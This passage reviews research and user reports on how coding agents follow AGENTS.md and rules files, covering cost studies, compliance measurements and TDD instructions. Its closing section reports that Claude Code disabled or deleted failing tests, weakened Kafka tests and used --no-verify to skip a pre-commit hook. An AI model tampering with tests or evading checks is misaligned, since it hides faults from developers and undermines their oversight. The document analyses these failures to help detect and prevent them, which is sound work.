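One instruction file changed how an agent tested its work. The AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it always loaded and 1.67 times in the selective condition. Its average time per attempt was 2,689 seconds without the file, 2,066 with it always loaded and 2,032 in the selective condition. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, and Khatri found it while exploring the data, so it may not replicate. It is plausible, though, because the agent couldn't easily have known about the delay before its first full run.

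### Why Lulla and colleagues found savings

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that AGENTS.md made agents faster. The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 tasks from ten repositories, once with the root AGENTS.md file and once without it. With the file, median runtime fell 28.6%, from 98.6 seconds to 70.3, and median output tokens fell 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440.

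The second figure counts only output tokens. Coding agents use far more input tokens than output tokens, and the median input in these runs was over 116,000 tokens. The median total of input and output tokens rose by 1.3% with the file, and the change in total tokens wasn't significant. It would therefore be misleading to say that AGENTS.md cuts token use by 17%.

Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement with Gloaguen and colleagues, who measured cost in dollars and in steps:

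- Lulla and colleagues used only small pull requests, with at most 100 changed lines in at most five files. The CTXBENCH fixes averaged 119 changed lines, and the largest had 1,973.
- They selected AGENTS.md files that covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose. They didn't require testing instructions, which raised costs in the other study.
- They tested one agent on ten repositories, so a few projects with especially helpful files could have had a large influence.

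The choice of agent is a less convincing explanation for the studies' disagreement. Khatri suggests that it matters because one study used Codex and the other used agents from the Claude family, and different tasks are borderline for each. But Gloaguen and colleagues ran two of their four pairings in Codex, and GPT-5.2 had the largest cost increase with developer-written files, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task. Its reasoning tokens, which normally count as output, also increased. Two closely related models therefore changed in opposite directions, so the tasks and the files are more likely causes.

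Lulla and colleagues also didn't measure whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but a real attempt can still produce wrong code. A faster run is an improvement only if the work is just as good, and the studies that did measure correctness suggest that it probably was.

### Do irrelevant rules help too?

Zhang and colleagues report the main contrary result. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks that it had solved once or twice in three attempts without rules. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks with no rules and 56.9% to 63.8% with rules, depending on which of seven rule files it used. Rules drawn at random from other people's projects did as well as expert-selected ones, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind. They suggest that any set of instructions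 prompts the agent to work more carefully.

None of the seven gains was statistically significant on its own. The researchers rely on all seven being positive, which they calculate would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but all seven used the same set of runs without rules. If those runs scored low by chance, every rule file would look helpful. This may well have happened, because a second experiment on the same 58 tasks gave 60.3% without rules, which is higher than three of the seven rule files had scored in the first.

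A smaller comparison in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) also gives little reason to expect a general improvement. The pass rate was 50.2% without rules and 49.8% with publicly available rules, which also led to longer code. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, asked agents to rebuild five small Python libraries using only an AGENTS.md file, and found that including every category of instruction didn't reliably improve the result. They had no condition without a file, so their experiment compares kinds of content and doesn't test whether having a file helps.

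Zhang and colleagues also removed 18 rules one at a time, using 35 of the tasks. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered success by 20 percentage points, or seven tasks. All three rules that seemed to help were prohibitions, and all four that seemed to hurt were instructions to do something, including one to read the test files. This pattern is only weak support for a ban on test edits, because it disappears if only changes of more than ten points count. The result for the refactoring rule also wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for testing 18 rules.

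### Instructions to work test-first

Anthropic recommends tests because they give an agent a check it can run. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested whether telling an agent to follow test-driven development (TDD) is enough to get that benefit. The study focused on regressions, which are tests that passed before the agent's change and failed after it.

One experiment tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model compressed to fit on consumer hardware, on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the prompt told the agent to write tests before implementing the fix. In another, the agent also had a "test map", a text file listing the tests related to each source file. The researchers' tool builds the map by tracing which functions call or import others. After a change, the agent could look up the files it had edited and run the listed tests.

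| Result | Ordinary prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Tests broken, leaving out five tasks | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Alonso and colleagues call the rise from 6.08% to 9.94% the "TDD Prompting Paradox". They suggest that the long instructions took up space in a 32,000-token context window and encouraged more ambitious changes.

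However, the difference depends largely on a few tasks. The last row, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out five tasks that the paper lists as having severe regressions, and without them the three conditions are almost the same. On one task from Django, a web framework, the agent broke four of 352 tests with the ordinary prompt and all 352 with the TDD instructions. Those 348 additional failures exceed the net increase of 237 across all tasks.

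Each condition ran only once, so one bad patch on a project with many tests can determine the result. Breaking 352 tests is still a serious failure, and leaving out the worst cases naturally shrinks the difference between conditions. The test map's advantage came partly from the agent producing no patch for four of the five tasks when it had the map. A developer may prefer no patch to a destructive one, but producing no patch isn't the same as learning to repair the code safely.

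A follow-up tested another small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 25 tasks. The model solved eight with the test map and six without it, and caused no regressions either way. The researchers did no significance tests in either experiment and caution that larger models may respond differently to TDD instructions.

Results with a commercial agent are mixed. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) measures the effect of individual skills on tasks in real repositories. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 records, pick out its results for two TDD skills used by Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5:

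| Skill | Tasks | Solved without the skill | Solved with it | Average tokens without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General TDD workflow | 14 | 21.4% | 28.6% | 83,000 and 148,000 |
| TDD for Spring Boot, a Java framework | 10 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 374,000 and 236,000 |

Each change in success amounts to one task, and the token counts moved in opposite directions, so these results don't show that TDD instructions generally help, hurt or increase token use.

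In another experiment the survey describes, Qwen3.6-27B solved one of ten tasks without the general TDD skill and one with the skill's text in context. It solved four when an adapter, a small trained addition to the model, replaced the text. Ten tasks are too few to prove much, but the result fits the survey's point that having instructions, following them and benefiting from them are separate things to measure.

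Models may also follow tests less reliably than the vendors' advice assumes. According to Liang and colleagues' summary of *Do LLMs Really Follow Tests?*, Qwen3.6-27B implemented either of two alternative rules every time the prompt described the rule in words. When only the tests showed which rule applied, it switched correctly 60.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A developer who asks an agent to satisfy tests should therefore also describe the intended behavior in words.

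None of these studies tested the workflow that Anthropic and Cursor recommend, in which the developer approves and commits the tests before the agent writes any code. The TDAD result is compatible with Anthropic's reason for recommending tests, because the test map makes it easier to run the right check. The result favors an instruction-file line such as "after changing `pricing.py`, run `pytest tests/test_pricing.py`" over a general order to use TDD.

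### What hidden tests miss

Benchmarks with hidden tests measure whether the finished code is correct. Researchers have to check separately whether the agent tampered with the visible tests.

Khatri's scoring program, for example, restores the relevant test files before adding the hidden tests, which erases any edits the agent made to those files. Gloaguen and colleagues checked by hand for cheating, such as looking up the pull request that contained the answer, and found none, but they checked only where the agents got their solutions. They also found that instruction files led to more testing, but they measured this by counting test runs, including any that followed an agent weakening an assertion.

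A ban on test edits could therefore work well without changing a benchmark score. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and edits the tests to hide its failure in 15 of the other 40. After the team adds the ban, the agent does this in only three. If it still can't solve those 40 tasks, its score remains 60%, but the developer now sees a failing test in 37 of them instead of 25.

Researchers could measure this with little extra work. Khatri's program already saves all of the agent's changes before it restores the test files, so researchers would only need to count the edits to existing tests and judge which ones were legitimate.

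## What is seen in real repositories and reported by users

Public repositories show which rules developers write and what agents commit while those rules are in force, and users' reports describe particular failures. This evidence is closer to everyday work than experiments, where researchers choose the rules and tasks. But because nobody controlled the conditions, it is harder to tell why an agent broke a rule, or whether it had received the rule at all.

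### How many projects protect their tests in writing

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 instruction files and found that testing was the most common kind of content, at 75.9%. This category covers procedures and commands for running tests. Instructions for running tests do not forbid an agent from changing them. In one example, the file lists the running time of each test suite and includes an instruction to test the application the way a user would. Voria and colleagues report that test commands were also common in the popular repositories that Ardic, Olsthoorn and Zaidman sampled.

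The closest thing to a count of bans comes from Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*. This census covers 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub repositories, of which 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level in October 2026. Language models split the files into single statements and sorted them by subject. In 2,586 files they found at least one rule about writing tests, and these are some of the things those files require or prohibit:

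| Subject of the rule | Files that require it | Files that prohibit it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding tests along with a change | 28.2% | 1.9% |
| Adding a test for each bug fix | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| Working test-first | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Trivial tests | 3.6% require tests worth having | 8.1% |
| Skipping, weakening or deleting tests | 3.1% require keeping tests intact | 4.9% |

The last row covers about 127 files that prohibit tampering and 80 that seem to make the same demand in positive terms. Some files may do both, so the total is between 127 and 207, or 2–3% of all the files Zarzycki analyzed. About 730 files require new tests with each change, so developers apparently ask agents for tests several times as often as they protect existing ones.

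The true share of projects with a ban could be much higher. A line such as "if a test fails, fix the code" might count as a rule about workflow, and Zarzycki broke down the requirements for only four subjects. The classification is also unreliable. When Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers, the labels matched on the specific subject in only 32–37% of cases. The census also leaves out instruction files in subfolders, developers' private files, and bans that developers type into prompts, as Anthropic and Cursor recommend for test-first work.

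Most rules also lack the explanation that Anthropic recommends. According to Zarzycki, 74.0% of directives give no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of their rules.

### Turning instructions into checks on commits

Voria and colleagues ran the main study of whether agents follow instruction files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of these files from 268 repositories and linked each version to the commits that agents made while it was current, for a total of 6,541 commits. They kept only commits with strong evidence that an agent wrote them, such as a bot account.

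A language model first extracted candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept those that were explicit, described a concrete action, and could be checked by looking at the resulting files. "Run the linter before committing" fails the last condition because running a linter leaves no trace in the code.

For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, each pair with one commit that follows the instruction and one that breaks it. For "never edit files under tests/", the first commit might fix `pricing.py`, and the second might change the expected price in `tests/test_pricing.py` from 180 to 190. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and at least one of the other nine scripts classified mostly the same pairs correctly.

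They then ran each accepted script on the real commits. To avoid checking a rule about Python names against a change to a settings file, they considered only commits that touched a type of file found in the invented examples. Many instructions dropped out along the way:

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, concrete and checkable from the files | 6,552 |
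| With an accepted script | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

The scripts are the weakest part of the study. The researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that 67 of them, or 71.3%, checked what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If an instruction called for test files with names "such as `test_pricing.py`", such a script would reject any other name and wrongly report a violation.

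Other faults make agents look more obedient than they are. Of the 4,123 accepted scripts, 62.3% mark a commit as compliant when it contains nothing relevant to the rule. The file-type filter removes many such commits, but not all.

### Rules that agents follow always or never

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few instructions were near that average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% in only some of the relevant commits.

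Part of this split comes from the small number of commits per instruction. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 of the 2,053 instructions had exactly one. A single commit can only give a rate of 0% or 100%, and an agent that usually follows a rule can easily have a perfect record over three commits by luck.

Small numbers of commits can't fully explain this, though. If agents followed every rule at random 60% of the time, 72% of rules with three commits would have a mixed record, and the share would be higher for rules with more commits. Only 12.7% of rules with at least three commits had one. Among rules with at least five commits, the share was 13.8%, compared with the 91% or more expected by chance.

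Voria and colleagues conclude that a rule in an instruction file works more like a switch than a dial. That may be right, and it would make sense for many conventions, since a model that has settled on one way of naming functions will probably name the next one the same way. But a faulty checking script would produce the same pattern, because it would probably make the same mistake on every commit. The scripts also check whole files instead of only the lines that changed. If a file already contains ten badly named functions, every commit that touches it can fail the naming rule, even if the agent names its own function correctly.

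For the same reasons, the 37.3% doesn't establish that agents ignore more than a third of the rules they are given. The paper sometimes treats the figure as a minimum, on the grounds that permissive scripts can only hide violations. But scripts that demand an example word for word raise the figure, as do old violations that count against the agent. Elsewhere the researchers acknowledge both problems and say they can't work out the net effect.

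#### Instructions about testing

Agents followed testing instructions less often than most other categories. For the 270 testing instructions the researchers could evaluate, the mean rate was 49.2% and the median 37.5%. For implementation details, such as naming and code style, the mean was 63.6% and the median 100%. This was the only difference between two categories that remained statistically significant when the researchers required at least three or at least five commits per instruction, and its effect size was small.

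Checking commits one at a time may overstate how often agents neglect tests. Half of the commits changed only one file. If a rule requires a test with every change, and an agent commits a function first and its test next, a script may report a violation for the first commit even though the finished work obeys the rule. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The study gives no separate rate for bans on editing tests and probably contains very few. If the 2–3% from Zarzycki's census applied here, 621 file versions would include 12 to 19 bans. If these survived the later stages as often as other checkable instructions did, the researchers would have evaluated about four to six.

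Even with more cases, a rate calculated this way would be hard to interpret. A Python commit that changes only `pricing.py` would count as obeying the ban, whether or not the agent had a reason to edit the tests. Commits to source code are about three times as common in this dataset as commits to tests, so these easy cases would make up much of the total. A commit that updates a test after a deliberate price change would count as a violation, and one that hard-codes 180 in the price function as obedience.

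A more useful count would start with the 1,381 commits that touched test files. Researchers could pick out those that changed an existing assertion, read the request or issue behind each one, and compare projects that have a ban with similar projects that don't.

#### Copilot, Claude Code and Codex

The rates also differed between agents:

| Agent | Instructions evaluated | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
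|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Code | 799 | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Codex | 117 | 51.2% | 100.0% |

Copilot's lead over Claude Code was still statistically significant when the researchers required more commits per instruction. Its lead over Codex was not, but few Codex instructions met the stricter requirement. Claude Code and Codex did not differ significantly at any threshold.

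The results for the three products are not directly comparable, because each agent worked in different repositories, under different instruction files and often in different programming languages. A team that mainly writes easy naming rules for Copilot will see more compliance than a team that writes demanding workflow rules for Claude Code. The evidence that an agent wrote a commit also differs, since some agents commit from their own bot account and others leave only a note in the commit message. Voria and colleagues therefore describe the difference between agents as an association and do not claim that the choice of agent caused it.

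### What a commit leaves out

A commit contains the changed files and a short message, but not the agent's context window, so it can't show whether the agent had read the rule.

An agent can comply with a rule without having read it. Most models write Python function names in lowercase with underscores because most Python code does, so they will usually appear to follow a rule that asks for this even if they never read it. Voria and colleagues did not test the same agents without the instruction for comparison. They expect the problem to be limited because they selected concrete directives, which tend to be specific to a project, but a concrete rule can still describe common practice. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, one agent followed more than half of the rules but hardly ever opened them.

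It is equally hard to tell from a commit why a rule was violated. The harness may not have loaded the file. The model may have had the rule in context and disregarded it. The developer may have asked for an exception in the prompt, in which case the agent was following instructions. Mined commits can therefore be used to estimate how often the finished work matches the written rules, but not to identify which of these causes to fix.

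The two failures need different fixes. If the rule didn't load, the developer has to correct a filename, a header or a loading mode, because stronger wording won't make it load. If the model had the rule and broke it, the developer should look for conflicting instructions or block the action outright; moving the file won't help.

### Reports of ignored rules in Cursor

Users' complaints sometimes contain the details that commits lack. In late November 2025 or soon after, a Cursor user posted a small test repository in the forum thread *Rules not being applied as expected*. It contained three simple rules, each of which made the agent add a food recommendation to its answers, such as a new ethnic cuisine. One rule was supposed to load when a matching file was in use, one through a link in another rule, and one when the model judged it relevant. The user then asked what a file called `mary.py`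 did and looked for the recommendations:

| How the rule should reach the model | Composer 1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By file pattern | Not followed | Not followed | Not followed |
| By a link in another rule | Not followed | Followed | Followed |
| By the model's judgment | Not followed | Not followed | Followed |

This rule makes a good test because no model recommends cheese by default while explaining Python code, so when the recommendation appears, the rule must have reached the model. A model might follow many of the rules in mined commits without having seen them.

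The rule with the file pattern probably never loaded. Three models of differing reliability all failed to follow it, while two of them followed equally trivial rules that were delivered in other ways. For the other two rules, whether the rule loaded depends partly on the model's compliance, because the model has to decide to open the text before it can follow it. Composer 1 may have received a link or a description and ignored it.

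A Cursor employee replied that this was a known issue and that "rules apply inconsistently, especially with glob patterns and intelligent context". These are the two conditional modes the user had tested directly. The employee suggested marking critical rules as always applied, or naming them in the request.

Cursor's interface didn't help the user find the cause. The list of active rules never included conditional rules, even when the model had plainly followed one, and the employee eventually agreed that this was a separate bug. The user also asked to see the full text the model received, to check whether a rule had failed to load or the model had disregarded it, but was told that Cursor had no built-in way to show that text.

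#### Always-on rules

The advice to use the always-on mode is sensible, but other users reported trouble with that mode too. In the thread *Why does Cursor ignore rules?*, one user described a 382-line project rules file, marked `alwaysApply: true`, that prescribed a fixed format for every response. The agent did not use the format when the user asked it to examine a database. In another conversation, the user first asked "who are you?", and the agent read the rules and followed them in the next task. On a longer task, it included the message required after the work but left out the one required before it.

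This could be either kind of failure. If the agent had to open the file to answer the question, the text may not have been in its context before. If the text was there from the start, the question may only have drawn the agent's attention to it. The half-followed format is easier to classify. An agent that produces the second message has evidently received the rule, so omitting the first looks like a failure to obey it.

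Another user in the thread had a rule that every test file must go in `/tests`, in folders that mirror the source code, and never next to the code it tests. Cursor created a test folder beside the service it was testing. When asked why, it apologized for ignoring the rule and corrected the mistake.

The apology doesn't prove that the model had the rule when it made the mistake. A model may open the rule only after the user mentions it, or may accept the user's account without checking. The user didn't say which loading mode the rule had, which was one of the first things Cursor's employee asked. The employee again described the inconsistency as a known issue and advised repeating critical rules in the prompt. Repeating them would help whether the rule was never loaded or was loaded and ignored, so it wouldn't show which had happened.

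One participant later reported solving the problem by simplifying the rules and removing contradictions. This suggests that Cursor had loaded the rules but the agent hadn't followed them, because contradictions in the text shouldn't affect whether it loads. It also suggests that some complaints about ignored rules arise because no agent could follow the rules in full.

Both threads begin with versions of Cursor from the last three months of 2025, and the company has since changed how its rules work. The threads show that these failures happened to particular users and that the company recognized the problem, but not how often it happened. People seldom start a thread to report that a rule worked, and nobody knows how many sessions there were for each complaint.

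A developer can adapt the food recommendation to check whether an important rule has loaded. For example, the file that bans test edits could also tell the agent to end its first message with an unusual word. If the word appears, the file has loaded, and any later edit to a test is a failure to obey, unless compaction removed the rule first. If the word doesn't appear, the file may still have loaded, because agents also fail to follow harmless instructions, as McMillan's experiment with a required comment showed.

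### An agent that removed tests in order to commit

Test tampering is more serious than misplaced files or missing messages because it can hide a fault. Chris Richardson, a software architect, describes it in his post *Claude Code: Allow Bash(git commit:\*) considered harmful*. He had Claude Code work through a plan one task at a time, writing tests, then the code, then committing the result. According to Richardson, it often tried to commit while tests were failing and argued at length that the failures didn't matter. Sometimes it disabled the failing tests, removed the parts that failed, or deleted the tests altogether.

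In one case, the failing tests read messages from Kafka, a system that passes data between programs. Claude proposed to "simplify" them so they checked only whether the data had reached the database. The simplified tests could have passed even if the messages never arrived.

Richardson doesn't mention a written rule against any of this, so his account is evidence of tampering but not of disobedience to an instruction file. To stop the tampering, he first added a pre-commit hook that ran all the tests and rejected the commit if any test failed or was disabled. Claude Code regularly got around this by adding `--no-verify` to the commit command, which tells Git to skip the hook. Once, it noted that the hook was blocking disabled tests and proposed removing the test files instead.

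The hook made things worse in that instance. Its check for disabled tests gave the agent a reason to delete them, because a deleted test can't fail or count as disabled. A disabled test at least stays in the project, where someone may notice it and turn it back on.

Richardson then blocked `git commit` in Claude Code's settings and gave the agent a small tool that makes commits for it. Because the agent no longer writes the command, it can't add the option that skips the hook. He reports that Claude Code usually tries `git commit` first, fails, and switches to the tool. When the hook rejects a commit, the agent now tries to fix the tests, and he hasn't seen it delete test code or the hook since.

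The improvement is plausible, but the new arrangement, like the old one, doesn't forbid deleting tests. If an agent removes the one failing test, the rest of the suite passes, no test is disabled, and the tool makes the commit. Richardson doesn't say how many tasks he has run since the change. Comparing the test files with the version on the main branch would detect the deletion.

The Agentic AI Foundation recommends branch protection and automated checks on the project's server for enforcement. Unlike Richardson's hook, these run outside the developer's machine, so `--no-verify` can't bypass them.
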